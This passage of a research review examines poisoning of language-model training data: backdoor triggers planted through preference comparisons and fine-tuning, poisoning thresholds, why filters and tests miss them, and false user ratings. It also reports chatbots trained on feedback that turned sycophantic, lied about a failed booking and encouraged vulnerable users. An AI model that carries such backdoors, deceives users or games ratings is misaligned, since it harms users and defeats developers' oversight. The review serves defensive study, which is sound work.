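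### Dishonest platforms and poisoned AI annotators

To use RankPoison, an attacker needs the whole dataset and a model that can judge the safety of its answers. Few annotators have the whole dataset, but the dishonest training platform that Entezami and Naseh studied has both. They found that the platform could steer the trained model toward undesirable behaviour on one topic by flipping the customer's labels on that topic. The customer's own copy of the data is unchanged, so relabelling it would not expose the attack. To detect it, the customer would have to test the trained model on the affected topic, or train a second model on different software and compare the two.

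Using AI annotators adds another stage at which corruption can grow or shrink. In experiments published in March 2026, a small annotator model trained on data that was 5% to 20% poisoned passed the damage on to a larger model.

The way an annotator model turns its scores into labels could make the damage worse. In the houseplant example, 46 flips changed the vote from 120–30 for answer A to 76–74 for answer B. A developer who trained directly on those votes would get a model that scored the two answers almost equally. But if an annotator model learned from the same votes and always picked the more likely winner, it would choose B every time, and the next model would learn that everyone prefers B.

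The same rule can also erase the effect of an attack that falls just short. After 40 flips, A would still lead by 80 to 70, so the annotator would choose A every time. The developer could avoid both extremes by recording the annotator's probability for each answer instead of only its choice. The larger model would then learn the near tie, which is still wrong but a much smaller error than unanimous support for B.

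## Poisoned pairs that act only when a trigger appears

In many experiments that plant a backdoor through preference data, a trigger in the prompt makes the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Estimates of the share of comparisons an attacker has to poison range from 0.5% to 5%. They differ partly because researchers used different training methods and chose the poisoned comparisons differently. They also depend on whether the attacker has poisoned an earlier stage of training as well, a factor that most studies left out.

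### Early thresholds for PPO and DPO

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found that poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to corrupt a reward model, but that about 5% had to be poisoned before the backdoor carried over to a policy trained with PPO.

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a workshop in 2024) concluded that DPO was much easier to attack than PPO. Attacks on DPO worked with 0.5% of the data poisoned, while attacks on PPO needed at least 4%. The data were the 42,537 harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, so 0.5% was about 212 comparisons.

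The 0.5% figure depends more on how the attacker chooses comparisons than on DPO itself. It applies to an attacker who can use a model trained on the clean data to find the most influential comparisons. When the researchers picked comparisons at random, DPO needed 4% to 5%, much like PPO. The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, for a poisoned Llama 2 7B's answers to triggered prompts.

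| Comparisons poisoned | Random, 2 passes | Selected, 2 passes | Random, 5 passes | Selected, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five passes through the data, 0.5% of selected comparisons did as much harm as 4% of random ones, but after two passes the selected ones did almost none. The threshold therefore also depends on how long the developer trains the model.

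The best comparisons to poison depend on the model. At the 0.5% level, those for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, and those for Llama 2 7B had almost nothing in common with either. An attacker who selects comparisons for one model may therefore gain little from the selection if the developer trains another.

Filters did not reliably find the poisoned comparisons. With 5% of the data poisoned, deleting the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned ones, and two methods based on unusual internal representations or gradients also failed. Deleting the comparisons with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned ones when the attacker had deliberately selected which to poison, but did poorly when the attacker had chosen at random.

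### Poisoning fine-tuning and preference data together

Most of these studies examined what poisoned preference data can do to an otherwise clean model. Fu and colleagues, for example, mainly poisoned the preference stage. But an attacker might also gain access to the example answers used in the earlier fine-tuning stage. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the two stages separately and together in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*.

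The researchers used Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model on 24,500 example answers, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. They then trained it on the HH-RLHF harmlessness comparisons, using either DPO or a reward model and PPO. In the main experiments, the attacker used the same trigger in both datasets. The researchers gave the finished model 250 new harmful requests and counted how often it complied, both with and without the trigger.

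Poisoning only the fine-tuning data seemed to do no lasting harm. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the fine-tuned model comply with more than 90% of requests containing the trigger and almost no others. But after DPO or PPO on clean data, the attack's success rate was near zero in all four models.

In Qwen3 1.7B, poisoned DPO data alone could create the backdoor, though this required more of it. The counts assume that the researchers used all 42,537 comparisons.

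| Refusals poisoned in fine-tuning | Comparisons poisoned in DPO | Poisoned records, roughly | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the DPO data as the same total budget as poisoning 1.5% of the DPO data, and conclude that an attacker does better to split the poison between stages. But these are percentages of very different totals, since 0.5% of the refusals is only about 23 examples. Counting records makes the split look even more efficient, because it used about 450 poisoned records instead of 640. The researchers also loosely call the two contributions additive, although poisoned refusals helped the attack only when the DPO data were poisoned too.

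The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, because the paper gives only one success rate for each budget and the researchers chose the poisoned examples at random. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports three backdoor experiments on Llama-3 8B in which success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were poisoned, even though the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

With PPO, the attack needed both poisoned comparisons and poisoned fine-tuning data. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons, or about 2,100, gave a success rate near zero when the fine-tuning data were clean. When 2% of the refusals were also poisoned, the attack worked on the three larger models. It failed on Qwen3 1.7B even with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. The paper labels its grid of PPO success rates as coming from Qwen3 1.7B, which must be a mistake, because the grid shows the combined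 attack succeeding.

A second measurement on Llama-3 8B supports the result. An unpoisoned reward model scored triggered answers lower than ordinary ones only when the attacker had poisoned both stages. In that test, 0.5% of the refusals was enough to lower the scores.

The experiments do not show that PPO is inherently safer than DPO. The KL penalty was three times as strong in the PPO runs, with β at 0.3 instead of 0.1. The runs also differed in which weights they trained: DPO updated all of the model's weights, while PPO updated only a small set of added weights.

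### How a stage can pass its own test

PPO can reinforce only what the model already writes. In an invented example, a cleanly fine-tuned model complies with one triggered request in 10,000, and poisoned fine-tuning raises this to 90%. An honest reward model scores a refusal 2 points above compliance, while a poisoned one does the reverse when it sees the trigger. With β = 0.3, the formula for the ideal policy divides or multiplies the odds of compliance by e^(2/0.3), or about 786. The finished policy then complies with triggered requests at these rates:

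| Fine-tuning data | Honest reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Almost 0% | 7% |
| Poisoned | 1% | Over 99.9% |

When a clean model is trained with a poisoned reward model, training would probably change its behavior less than the formula predicts, because PPO learns from answers the model samples. If the model complies with triggered prompts once in 10,000 times, there is an 82% chance that none of its first 2,000 answers to those prompts will comply and be rewarded.

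A developer who tests the fine-tuning data by following it with clean preference training would see 1%, while one who tests the preference data on a clean starting model would see 7%. Both might accept their results, but neither could predict the effect of combining the two datasets. Sanderson and colleagues call this the single-attacker illusion. A threshold such as 5% for PPO therefore describes one starting model and may not hold for another.

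DPO depends less on what the model already writes because it trains on the answers in the preference dataset. Poisoned fine-tuning still helps the attack by making the model more likely to produce the answers that DPO teaches it to rank highly.

Sanderson and colleagues go further and say that clean preference training only deactivates a backdoor. Their two-stage attacks are weak evidence for this, because the model went straight from poisoned fine-tuning to poisoned preference training, so the backdoor was still active when the second stage began. Their three-stage experiment is a better test. They followed poisoned fine-tuning with clean DPO, then ran PPO with a reward model trained on 5% poisoned data. On both Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B, clean DPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned reward model did not bring it back. A backdoor planted at the DPO stage did survive into PPO.

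This suggests that running DPO on a small, trusted set of comparisons before using less trusted data could be a practical defence. It may work only if the trusted comparisons train against the behaviour the attacker wants. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during pretraining that made a software agent run an attacker's command. They then fine-tuned the agent on clean data and trained it with DPO on clean HH-RLHF comparisons. In their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, DPO only reduced the share of triggered prompts on which the attack worked at least once in 32 tries from 92.0% to 91.3%.

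Training on HH-RLHF teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which the attacker in the other study wanted to prevent, but the dataset has little to do with terminal commands. Hu and colleagues also used a learning rate one fifth as high, so their DPO stage may have changed the model less.

Clean training can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found that clean training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised the rate of a behaviour planted during fine-tuning from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98% on training prompts, because the behaviour also earned more reward. Sanderson and colleagues, who describe GRPO as using automatically checked rewards, do regard it as robust to preference poisoning because it needs no preference labels.

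The combined attacks on PPO and DPO worked when both datasets shared a trigger. Two attackers working independently would probably choose different ones. Sanderson and colleagues simulated this on Llama-3 8B by poisoning 1% of the fine-tuning refusals with one trigger and 1% of the DPO comparisons with another. An unpoisoned reward model gave the finished model's answers an average score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Using both triggers together gave about the same result as the DPO trigger alone. In a similar test with PPO, neither trigger had much effect. The greater danger is therefore a single attacker with access to both datasets, such as a supplier that sells both example answers and comparisons.

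### A fraction of the data or a number of examples

Poisoning 2% of the HH-RLHF harmlessness data means corrupting about 850 comparisons. If success depends on the fraction of the data poisoned, an attacker would need to corrupt 20,000 comparisons in a dataset of one million. If it depends on the number of poisoned comparisons, 850 would still be enough, although they make up less than 0.1% of the larger dataset.

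The best evidence on trigger-activated poisoning comes from pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained each configuration three times. The trigger was meant to make a model produce gibberish.

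The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. But most of the added clean examples were ordinary instructions. The researchers kept the number of clean refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples, so the experiment does not show what a large increase in refusals would do.

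These results probably occur because clean data seldom contains the trigger. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B in 88% of 10,000 honest comparisons, and an attacker adds 50 comparisons that favour B. If nothing distinguishes the new comparisons from the honest ones, they lower A's lead in log-odds only from 1.99 to 1.95. The attacker would need to add 7,600 comparisons to tie the vote, and ten times as many if the dataset were ten times as large.

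Now suppose that the 50 added prompts contain a trigger and the honest ones do not. The model can learn an exception, which we can represent as a weight u that reduces A's lead only when the trigger is present. Honest comparisons do not involve u, so they do not push against it. If A's ordinary lead is 2, and the training loss is a sum over comparisons with a penalty of u²/2, training settles where

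u = 50σ(2 − u),

which gives u ≈ 4.35. With the trigger, B leads by 2.35. Without it, A still leads by 2. Adding a million honest comparisons would change neither result, whereas an attacker who wants to move a whole policy to a target needs flips in proportion to the dataset. DPO is poorly placed to resist the exception, since it makes no allowance for uncertainty where honest data offer no coverage.

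The example depends on how the developer sets up training. If the loss is an average and the penalty stays fixed, extra clean data makes the poisoned comparisons count for less, so their fraction matters again. But language models train in many small steps, and Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. That would also make the number of poisoned comparisons matter more than their fraction.

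Clean data can weaken a backdoor even if it never contains the trigger. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, clean comparisons suppressed the backdoor by making refusal more likely in general. In the example above, later training that raised A's ordinary lead from 2 to 8 would outweigh the exception. But when clean and poisoned examples are mixed, the poisoned ones keep reinforcing the exception. Souly and colleagues also found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

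Damage that does not depend on a trigger behaves differently. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse language models predicted clean text after pretraining on partly corrupted data. The loss of quality was roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned fraction and C and a are constants fitted to the results. In preference data, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that making a model generally harmful without a trigger required poisoning about 25% of the comparisons, even when they carefully selected which ones to poison. With a trigger, poisoning 0.5% could have a clear effect. We would expect this difference if honest comparisons counteract the attack without a trigger but have little effect on the attack with one.

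Some backdoors need more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold, as in the work of Souly and colleagues, but the threshold was higher. The attack never succeeded with fewer than 750, even when poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Hu and colleagues studied an agent backdoor and found that 250 poisoned pretraining documents had no effect in any of the single runs they tried. A model may need more examples to learn a more complicated behaviour.

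None of these experiments tested preference data. No published study seems to have held the number of poisoned comparisons fixed while varying the number of clean ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same harmlessness data as Sanderson and colleagues, so their thresholds fit either explanation.

The closest evidence for preference data weakly suggests that a backdoor's strength depends on the fraction of data poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples. Rando and Tramèr found that two passes of PPO with 3% of the data poisoned produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, although the policy saw more poisoned prompts in total. The evidence is weak because the second pass repeated the same prompts instead of adding new ones.

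The fraction of poisoned comparisons might matter more than their number for PPO, because in a training run of fixed length, the share of prompts that contain the trigger determines how often the policy is trained on them. A fixed number of poisoned comparisons might be enough to corrupt a reward model on a very large dataset, while the trigger appears too rarely in training for the policy to learn the behaviour. DPO has no separate reinforcement learning stage, so the number could matter more. Until someone tests this, a developer should not assume that a larger preference dataset is safer.

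### Why ordinary tests miss the behaviour

The rarity that protects a trigger from clean training data also hides it from tests. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), a paper on models that classify molecules, includes a simple bound that applies to classifiers in general. Take a clean classifier and change its answers only on inputs that contain the trigger. Its error rate on clean data can rise by at most

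P(the input contains the trigger and the attacker's answer is wrong).

If a trigger occurs naturally in one prompt in 100,000, the error rate can rise by at most 0.001 percentage points. A test of 10,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of not including the trigger.

Actual training could also change other answers, but the side effects can be too small to notice. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After fine-tuning, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's command in response to 300 ordinary terminal requests.

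A larger safety test still misses the poisoned behavior if none of its prompts contain the trigger. A model that refuses 10,000 harmful requests without the trigger may comply with all of them when the trigger is present. Developers could search for a one-word trigger by trying each of 50,000 common words, but those words can form 125 trillion three-word sequences.

Some backdoored behaviours also appear on ordinary prompts, as the brand mentions did in Fu and colleagues' experiments. *SilentCall* reports that clean examples keep the behaviour tied to its trigger. If poisoned examples outnumber them, the behaviour starts to appear on prompts without the trigger, and a developer can catch it without knowing what the trigger is. An attacker therefore has to use enough poisoned examples to create the backdoor but few enough to keep it hidden.

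A developer can also measure how vulnerable a training process is by planting a harmless backdoor, such as one that makes the model end its answer with a particular word. The test should put the same trigger in both the fine-tuning examples and the comparisons, and check the model after the last stage of training. If only one of the datasets contains the trigger, the finished model might not respond to it. Llama-3 8B did not respond when the attacker poisoned only its fine-tuning examples or only its reward model's comparisons.

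## Feedback from ordinary users of a chatbot

Some developers train their models on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give a chatbot's answers, so anyone with an account can slightly influence training. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what a malicious user could achieve with these ratings.

In this threat model, the attacker is an ordinary user who chooses the prompt and rates the answer the model writes. The attacker cannot edit the answer or change other users' ratings. To teach the model a falsehood, the attacker has to get the model to write it and then give that answer a thumbs up. Paid annotators often work under the same restrictions, but they risk losing their jobs, whereas a banned user can open another account.

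### Training on single ratings

A thumbs up concerns only one output, so standard DPO has nothing to compare it with. Hillel and colleagues therefore relied mainly on Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method that Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed for such data. Each training example contains a prompt, one output and a label that marks the output as desirable or undesirable. In the basic version, the loss for one example is

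- 1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a thumbs up
- 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a thumbs down.

Here r = log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) measures how much more likely the output is under the policy than under the reference model, and z estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from that model. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge gains and losses against a reference point, which in KTO is z. KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

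Each rating's effect on the policy is proportional to σ(s)σ(−s), where s = β(r − z). This product peaks at 0.25 when s is 0 and falls to 0.007 when s is 5 or −5. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO may therefore ignore some mislabelled examples, because an upvoted output that the model has learned to avoid has little effect. It may also ignore correct ratings that are hard to learn from.

This protection is limited. When training starts from the reference model, r and z are 0 for every output, so true and false ratings have the same weight. KTO can discount a false rating only after the model has learned the opposite from other ratings, and honest users do not rate answers about an animal that an attacker has just made up.

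### What the false ratings changed

Hillel and colleagues ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They trained on 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback and stood in for the ratings of honest users. They tried to make the model treat invented animals as real, repeat false financial news and write insecure code.

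They first measured an upper bound by letting the attacker write training examples directly. The model then chose the falsehood on 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. Its score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, falling from 63.2% to 62.9%.

An attacker who could only write prompts and rate answers did less well:

| Goal | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
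|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about the animals 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time, so the ratings clearly had an effect. But the questions about animals had two options, so random guessing would pick the false one half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% may mean that the model had become uncertain, rather than that it had learned to treat the animal as real.

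The open questions are closer to what users ask, and on these the gap between the two attackers was very large. With datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model answered questions about the animals and the news much as it had before. It gave the attacker's answer only when the researchers poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and then only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to induce, which Hillel and colleagues attribute to the model already knowing how to write it, so that the poisoning had to strengthen an existing habit rather than add a new fact.

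With DPO, the model chose the falsehood in 11% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open answers. These effects are far smaller than those of KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable. The results show little more than that DPO is not immune.

The researchers built the training examples with a script that assigned the ratings automatically, and no users took part. They separately tested whether a user could get models to write the attacker's text, and succeeded in 43% of attempts with GPT-5, 47% with Qwen and 68% with Zephyr. This step therefore seems easy, but getting enough of the ratings into a provider's training data is harder.

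### How much one user's ratings count

Hillel and colleagues write that a single user could change a model for everyone, but in their main runs the attacker supplied a tenth of the data. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta report that users of the company's chatbot mark about 0.1% of replies with a heart, called a Love reaction. They trained a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of which had a Love reaction. An attacker would have had to leave all 100,000 of those reactions to supply a tenth of the dataset in upvotes.

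The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share, as it does for some backdoors. Hillel and colleagues found that 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones still made the model choose the false news 73% of the time. They suggest that the clean examples do little to counteract the false ones because they concern other subjects. This is plausible for an invented animal, but less so for a common coding task that many honest users also rate. Also, 100 poisoned examples in a million would be a hundred times more diluted than in their test.

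Sampling also reduces the number of false ratings that reach the training data. Suppose users leave 100,000 positive ratings a day, which is what Meta's rate would produce from 100 million replies. That is three million a month, and the developer picks 100,000 of them at random. Someone who left 200 false ratings that month would get about seven into the sample. To get 100 in, they would have to leave about 3,000, or 100 a day. One determined person could do this, but the activity would stand out.

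Meta's researchers trained the chatbot using best-of-N, with four of its own answers per prompt, so a false claim could spread only if the chatbot sometimes wrote it anyway. They scored the answers with a reward model based on Love reactions, combined with two others for helpfulness and safety. The Love reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so it might have given little extra reward for a single invented fact, but it would not have penalised one either.

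The claim about a single user is therefore unproven for a large provider. It is more believable for a small company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand ratings from its own customers, because 200 ratings from one person could be a tenth of the total.

### Account limits, filters and medians

Providers publish little about how they use ratings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating an answer can send the entire conversation into training, even if the user has opted out of training in general. An attacker can therefore offer a conversation for training by rating it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Neither page states how many ratings go into a training run, how much weight they carry or what filters the company applies.

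A provider could limit how many ratings from each account it uses for training. In the example above, a limit of ten a month would force the attacker to run 300 accounts instead of one. But this requires knowing which ratings came from the same account, and Anthropic removes the link to a user's ID before it uses feedback. Anthropic would have to apply the limit before that step or replace the ID with a random code, which would give users less privacy.

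The closest measurements of what dishonest users can do come from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated an attack that moved GPT-4o from third place to first with 1,668 false votes, about 2% of the number it already had. The attacker also had to send 110,000 prompts, because GPT-4o was seldom one of the two models shown. Logins, bot detection and limits on each user's activity make such an attack much more expensive. The site's operators knew of no real attempt at the time.

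Filters for suspicious votes helped only partly. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested a filter that discarded votes at odds with the models' usual win rates, but the strongest attacks still raised a model's rank by more than six places.

Filtering chatbot ratings is harder in one respect, because each user rates a different conversation and there is no usual result to compare each rating with. A provider could look for many ratings that promote the same unusual claim, or use a second model to check the claim before training on it. Han and colleagues tried a simpler filter, a safety classifier that removed ratings that seemed to reward unsafe behaviour. This made little difference, so they kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to counter them.

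The provider can also change how it combines people's preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one dishonest person can do great damage by exaggerating a preference about something nobody else cares about. Suppose nine users place no value on mentions of an invented animal, and a tenth, the attacker, rates as if each mention were worth 10 points. Averaging the ten values gives 1, so the model learns to mention the animal. Using the median instead gives 0, which prevents this.

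Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method of this kind. It estimates each person's reward weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and plans cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. Under their assumptions, nobody can gain much by lying. However, they prove that without extra assumptions, in the worst case, any method that removes all incentive to lie can achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction among k people.

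A chatbot provider would also struggle to apply the method, since most users leave too few ratings to reveal their individual preferences. And taking the median discards whatever matters to fewer than half of users, whether it is something an attacker made up or an accessibility feature that blind users need.

### Sincere ratings for the wrong answer

All these measures target false feedback, meaning ratings that don't reflect what the rater thinks. People can also sincerely reward a bad answer. Suppose a user asks whether a wilting basil plant will recover and, relieved to hear that it will, gives the chatbot a thumbs up. The plant has root rot and dies a week later. The user did not lie, and other users would probably have rated the answer the same way, so neither an account limit nor a median would help. The developer needs information the user lacked at the time, such as an expert's opinion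 or news of what happened to the plant.

Users sometimes give positive feedback on responses that they wanted but the developer did not. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives an example from chat logs, in which a user responded positively after getting a model past its safety training. That feedback may have been sincere, but a developer should still leave it out of the training data.

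The best-known case of a model that learned to please its users too much involved no known attacker. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. But this was an early assessment of several changes made at once, including some to the model's memory of past conversations, and OpenAI did not report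 how much the ratings contributed on their own.

Ratings also helped the update pass its tests. Before release, OpenAI gave it to a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. If people enjoy flattery, a test of whether they enjoyed the answers cannot detect it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

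Meta's experiment isolates the effect of ratings better, because Han and colleagues changed only the weight on the Love reward. They tested three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts from real users. The version with the highest weight received 28% more Love reactions than the one that ignored them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.7%, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. Users often leave a sincere heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so farewells were twice as likely as other replies to have one. The model therefore learned to end conversations instead of making them pleasant.

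### Learning whom to influence

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied in simulation how badly a chatbot could come to behave when trained on user feedback. A language model played the users and rated the chatbot's answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings with KTO, then repeated the process with the new version. Most experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all settings.

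In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight and the booking tool failed. The user could not see the error and tended to rate the chatbot badly if it admitted the failure. After training, the chatbot claimed to have made the booking, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because they gave high ratings when it did.

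Most people would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers also tested a population in which only 2% of users did. The chatbot learned to identify these users from background details in the prompt and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The behaviour worked like a backdoor, although nobody had planted it, because the other 98% of users did not see it and so could not correct it.

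The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. It still improved the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could have given developers false confidence. Removing conversations that another model flagged as harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking but learned to discourage the user from booking at all, which the other model often failed to flag.

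Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble and wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so we can't infer from their results how common such users are. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide some evidence from real users. They used a language model to search over 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

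Ratings were high even when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. But when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their own values, ratings were well below average, probably because many of these users had already expressed regret. The study could not compare each answer with a better one to the same prompt, so the high ratings do not prove that users preferred the distortion itself.

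Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite this kind of behaviour, then used the reward model to select one answer per prompt. The selected answers were about as likely to show the behaviour as answers picked at random. Training with this reward model would not have fixed the problem, but it probably would not have made it much worse, whereas training on users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might.
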